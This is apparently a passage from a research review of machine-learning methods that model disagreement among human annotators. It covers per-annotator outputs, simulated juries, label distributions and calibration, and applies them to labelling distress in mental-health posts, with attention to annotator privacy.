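Davani and colleagues tested a single model that predicts each annotator's label separately, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. A majority vote among the 18 predictions matched the annotators' actual majority with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models reached only 0.535, probably because each learned from one person's labels alone. On a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, the multi-annotator model did worse than the majority-label model on four of six emotions. It did slightly better on four of six when the researchers left out the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

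When there are thousands of annotators, researchers often use *learned profiles* instead. A profile is a short list of numbers that represents how one person tends to label. One network combines the profile with the text to predict that person's label, as a streaming service predicts how a customer will rate a film. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the labels, so nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean.

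In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used profiles to simulate a jury. The developer specifies who should sit on it, such as two people who have had depression and one who has not. The software draws many juries of that kind from the dataset's annotators, predicts each juror's label, and combines the labels within each jury by a vote or an average. It then reports the median jury's decision. For the night-shift post, A and E would sit on every such jury and outvote the third juror, so the answer would be "moderate". If the developer reversed the proportions, B and F would be the majority and the answer would be "mild".

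Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. The ordinary model was particularly poor at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12. The new model reduced this to 0.65, close to its 0.60 for white annotators. When online moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments.

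A fourth design predicts the *label distribution*, the share of annotators who would choose each label, without using annotators' identities. It needs only a count of the labels for each post. But it would predict the same distribution for the night-shift post if A and B had chosen "moderate" and E and F "mild", in which case depression would not explain the split.

| Design | What the dataset must record | Output for the night-shift post, if the predictions are right |
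|---|---|---|
| Single gold label | One label per post | "Mild" or "moderate", with no sign of a split |
| One output per annotator | Who gave each label, with many labels per person | A and E: moderate; B and F: mild |
| Learned profiles | Who gave each label | A and E: moderate; B and F: mild |
| Label distribution | How many people chose each label | 50% mild, 50% moderate |
| Simulated jury of three | Who gave each label, and whether each person has had depression | "Moderate" with two seats for people who have had depression, "mild" with one |

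### Which disagreements a model could learn

A model can predict how individual raters will label only if they label consistently. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for consistent habits in three collections of emotion labels. One was GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset that Davani and colleagues had used. Its raters could tick several emotions for each post, so the researchers compared the number of emotions each rater ticked with the number other raters ticked for the same posts.

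Of the 76 raters with enough data, half ticked within about 0.1 emotions per post of the others' average, and one ticked almost two more. Raters also differed in which neighbouring emotions they ticked together, such as sadness and grief, even after the researchers allowed for how many they ticked overall. Differences in the number of emotions ticked resemble differences in threshold, while differences in pairing are closer to differences in cues. A model with a separate output for each rater could learn both. However, the raters did not rate the same texts again, so the results do not show what share of the disagreement is stable.

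Some apparent disagreement comes from missing labels. In another of the collections, three people labelled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them chose an emotion for only 184. That person's labels matched another annotator's with an F1 of 0.08 when the researchers counted the blanks as disagreement, and 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. Those passages may also have been easier, because the other two annotators agreed more on them. Distress datasets could have a similar problem. If an annotator who has been suicidal skips the most upsetting posts and the software records "none", a model will learn nearly the opposite of what that person thinks.

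In the third collection, people rated the strength of each of six emotions from 0 to 3. They disagreed about twice as much over whether fear or anxiety was present as over whether anger was. But among those who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six. A scale from none to severe combines presence and strength, so a model trained on it may learn who tends to see distress at all without learning how people grade it.

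### Past labels and group membership

Knowing someone's demographic group seems to add little if a model already has their past labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each demographic group to Davani and colleagues' design and trained the resulting model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people. For women's labels, F1 was 62.23 out of 100 without gender layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random. One reason may be that a woman's past labels already reflect any effect of her gender, as well as the other ways she differs from other women.

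*Beyond Demographics* makes a more direct comparison. Orlikowski and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Alongside each text, the model received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both. The ID number lets the model link labels from the same person.

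On new texts rated by annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. Most of the benefit of demographics came from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, so it worked like an ID. Demographics had no consistent benefit for annotators with a common combination.

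The same thing may have happened in the jury study. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model group information but no individual IDs, its average error was 0.81, better than the ordinary model's 0.90 but much worse than the 0.61 it achieved with IDs. The group information included politics, religion and parenthood as well as the usual demographics, and that combination could have singled some people out.

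Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone for annotators absent from the training data. ID numbers also gave little or no improvement, because the model had never seen those annotators' IDs. They note that results elsewhere conflict. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while IDs made them worse.

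None of these designs has reliably predicted a newcomer's ratings from a description of that person. A jury or a label distribution still gives an answer, but that answer reflects the views of the people who labelled the training data. Identity prompts, which Aquilina and colleagues tried on the six Reddit communities, need no past labels but had mixed results. Having newcomers rate some posts first may be more promising, because the model could then use their labels.

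A history of depression could predict how someone rates distress better than age or gender does. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. Researchers could train a model on ratings from people with and without a history of depression, then check whether knowing that history improves predictions of ratings by new people from both groups.

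Researchers can also form groups from the labels themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clustered annotators who tended to agree and gave each cluster one output. This worked better than majority labels or a separate model of each annotator. Researchers could use the same method on distress labels to see whether annotators who have had depression end up in the same cluster. If they are spread evenly across the clusters, a model with one output for "lived experience" would mix several ways of reading.

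### Whom the models predict well

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, asked whether such models work equally well for everyone. They collected 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or ratings and tested 15 algorithms on each, including versions of Davani and colleagues' design, methods from recommender systems and simple averages. Each algorithm learned from about 95% of a dataset's labels and predicted the rest.

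The researchers calculated how often each annotator's labels differed from those of other people who rated the same texts. Within each dataset, algorithms made larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with others. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, normalised squared error was 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a four-level severity scale, this is equivalent to being one level off on about 22 more posts in every 100.

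Lowmanstone and colleagues had expected worse predictions for people who gave fewer labels, but the number of labels made no clear difference (estimated effect 0.001, −0.001 to 0.003). This seems to conflict with the GoEmotions results, where annotators with few labels appeared to be a problem. Their study, however, compared people within each dataset and did not add or remove anyone's labels, so it does not rule out that collecting more labels from everybody would produce a better model.

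These findings are discouraging when annotators with lived experience are a minority. Suppose ten people rate a post, and the two who have had depression choose "moderate" while the other eight choose "mild". Each of the two disagrees with eight of the nine other raters (89%), while each of the eight disagrees with only two (22%). If this happens often, the two will have high disagreement scores, and the model is likely to predict their ratings less accurately than the others', even though the project specifically wanted to keep their readings.

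Asking those two people for more labels might not help much. Recruiting more people like them could, because their disagreement scores would fall to 56% if the panel were evenly split. It is unknown whether the predictions would also improve. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not use annotators' backgrounds, and some of the annotators who disagreed most may have been careless. A person who labels at random disagrees with everyone and is impossible to predict, but someone who consistently rates one level higher than the others should be easy to predict despite also disagreeing often.

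Trying to improve accuracy could make matters worse for annotators in the minority. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want good predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. If those guidelines follow the majority's reading, the two annotators with depression may stop reporting their own reading. Davani and colleagues suggest keeping only the best-performing outputs when some annotators have few labels, but they warn that choosing the outputs that best match the majority could exclude people who dissent.

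### Retraining or calibration

A developer with a model trained on majority labels may not need to retrain it to predict a label distribution. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five crowdworkers for the severity of cyberbullying. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

The researchers compared retraining with *calibration*, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities. The simplest form is temperature scaling:

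probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the model's raw score for label k, and T is a single number chosen for the whole dataset. Suppose the scores for mild, moderate and severe are 1, 3 and 0. With T = 1, the probabilities are about 11%, 84% and 4%. With T = 2, they are about 23%, 63% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

Bisharat and colleagues measured the fit with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between predicted and actual shares, so a lower score is better. The best achievable score on this dataset was about 0.069 rather than zero, because five labels are only a sample of what annotators in general would say.

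| Model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Same model, temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Same model, more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same model, 12-number adjustment fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on label distributions, then adjusted in the same way | 0.137 | 70% |

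Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which required no information about disagreement. Retraining added only three percentage points. Without any adjustment, the retrained model scored 0.155, slightly worse than the original model after calibration. The 12-number adjustment worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to one label per comment instead of five.

The pattern was similar but weaker on other datasets. On a dataset about irony, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and retraining raised this to 67%. On one about abuse, the figures were 27% and 32%, so even the best method achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Retraining also brought no clear benefit on the 487 cyberbullying comments labelled severe, and severe posts would matter most when labelling distress.

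Calibration, like a new cut-off, applies the same adjustment to every text, so it cannot make up for differences in cues. In the cyberbullying study, the model's uncertainty barely distinguished comments that divided annotators from those that did not (AUC 0.54). Davani and colleagues had more success with individual outputs, whose spread followed annotators' actual disagreement more closely than ordinary measures of uncertainty did.

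Learning a label distribution also does not make a model equally good for every group. In the irony data, men's and women's majority labels differed on 26% of texts. Bisharat and colleagues compared a calibrated majority-label model with one that learned the distribution. The distribution model fitted both groups slightly better, with Brier scores falling from 0.212 to 0.205 for men and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women. The gap between the groups hardly changed, because the model gives one distribution per text and does not predict which group would choose which label.

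A platform could still use a predicted distribution of labels. If the model predicts that 20% of annotators would label a post "moderate", the platform could send it to a moderator even though "mild" is the most likely label. The 20% is a share of annotators, not the probability that the writer needs help, and it depends on who the annotators were. If few of them had ever been depressed, the readings of those few would make up only a small share of the distribution.

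### Mental-health text and annotators' privacy

None of these studies tested the designs on posts labelled for distress, and the emotion datasets are the closest they used. Learning With Disagreements, a competition in which teams predict individual annotators' labels or the distribution of labels, also focuses on other subjects. Its 2025 edition included datasets on sarcasm and irony, according to Lowmanstone and colleagues.

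The six-community Reddit data could support a first attempt at modelling several viewpoints because it has individual labels, though most raters labelled only about 30 posts. People in the jury study each labelled a similar number of items, but there were so many people that the dataset had more than 50 times as many labels. In datasets labelled by clinicians, a handful of people usually label many posts each. This suits a model with one output per annotator, but so few people cannot represent a whole profession.

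To build a jury with seats for people who have had depression, a developer also has to know which annotators have had it, and annotators may not want to tell an employer or a crowdwork platform that they have. If those with the most severe histories are the least willing to answer, the seats will go mostly to people with milder histories.

People who do answer could be identifiable. In the jury software, a developer can open a juror's page and see all of that person's labels and recorded background. Orlikowski and colleagues found that four ordinary attributes were enough to single out some annotators in a dataset. Adding a hospital stay for depression would single out more of them and reveal something far more sensitive. Removing names would not fully protect them, because a colleague might recognise the only nurse in their fifties on a small panel.

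Davani and colleagues recommend releasing anonymised individual labels with annotators' consent, but warn that anonymity is harder to protect when panels are small. Larger panels reduce the risk, but Orlikowski and colleagues add that developers must also combine the individual predictions effectively before anyone sees them. They also note that information about annotators is sometimes irrelevant to a model, and collecting it then may violate privacy for no benefit.

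Researchers could collect only the health information their question requires. To compare annotators who have had depression with those who have not, they need a yes-or-no answer from each annotator and perhaps whether a professional made the diagnosis, but not dates, medication or hospital records. They could store those answers separately from the labels and publish only group results. Clustering annotators by their labels requires no health information, although researchers would still need some to find out whether a cluster reflects lived experience.
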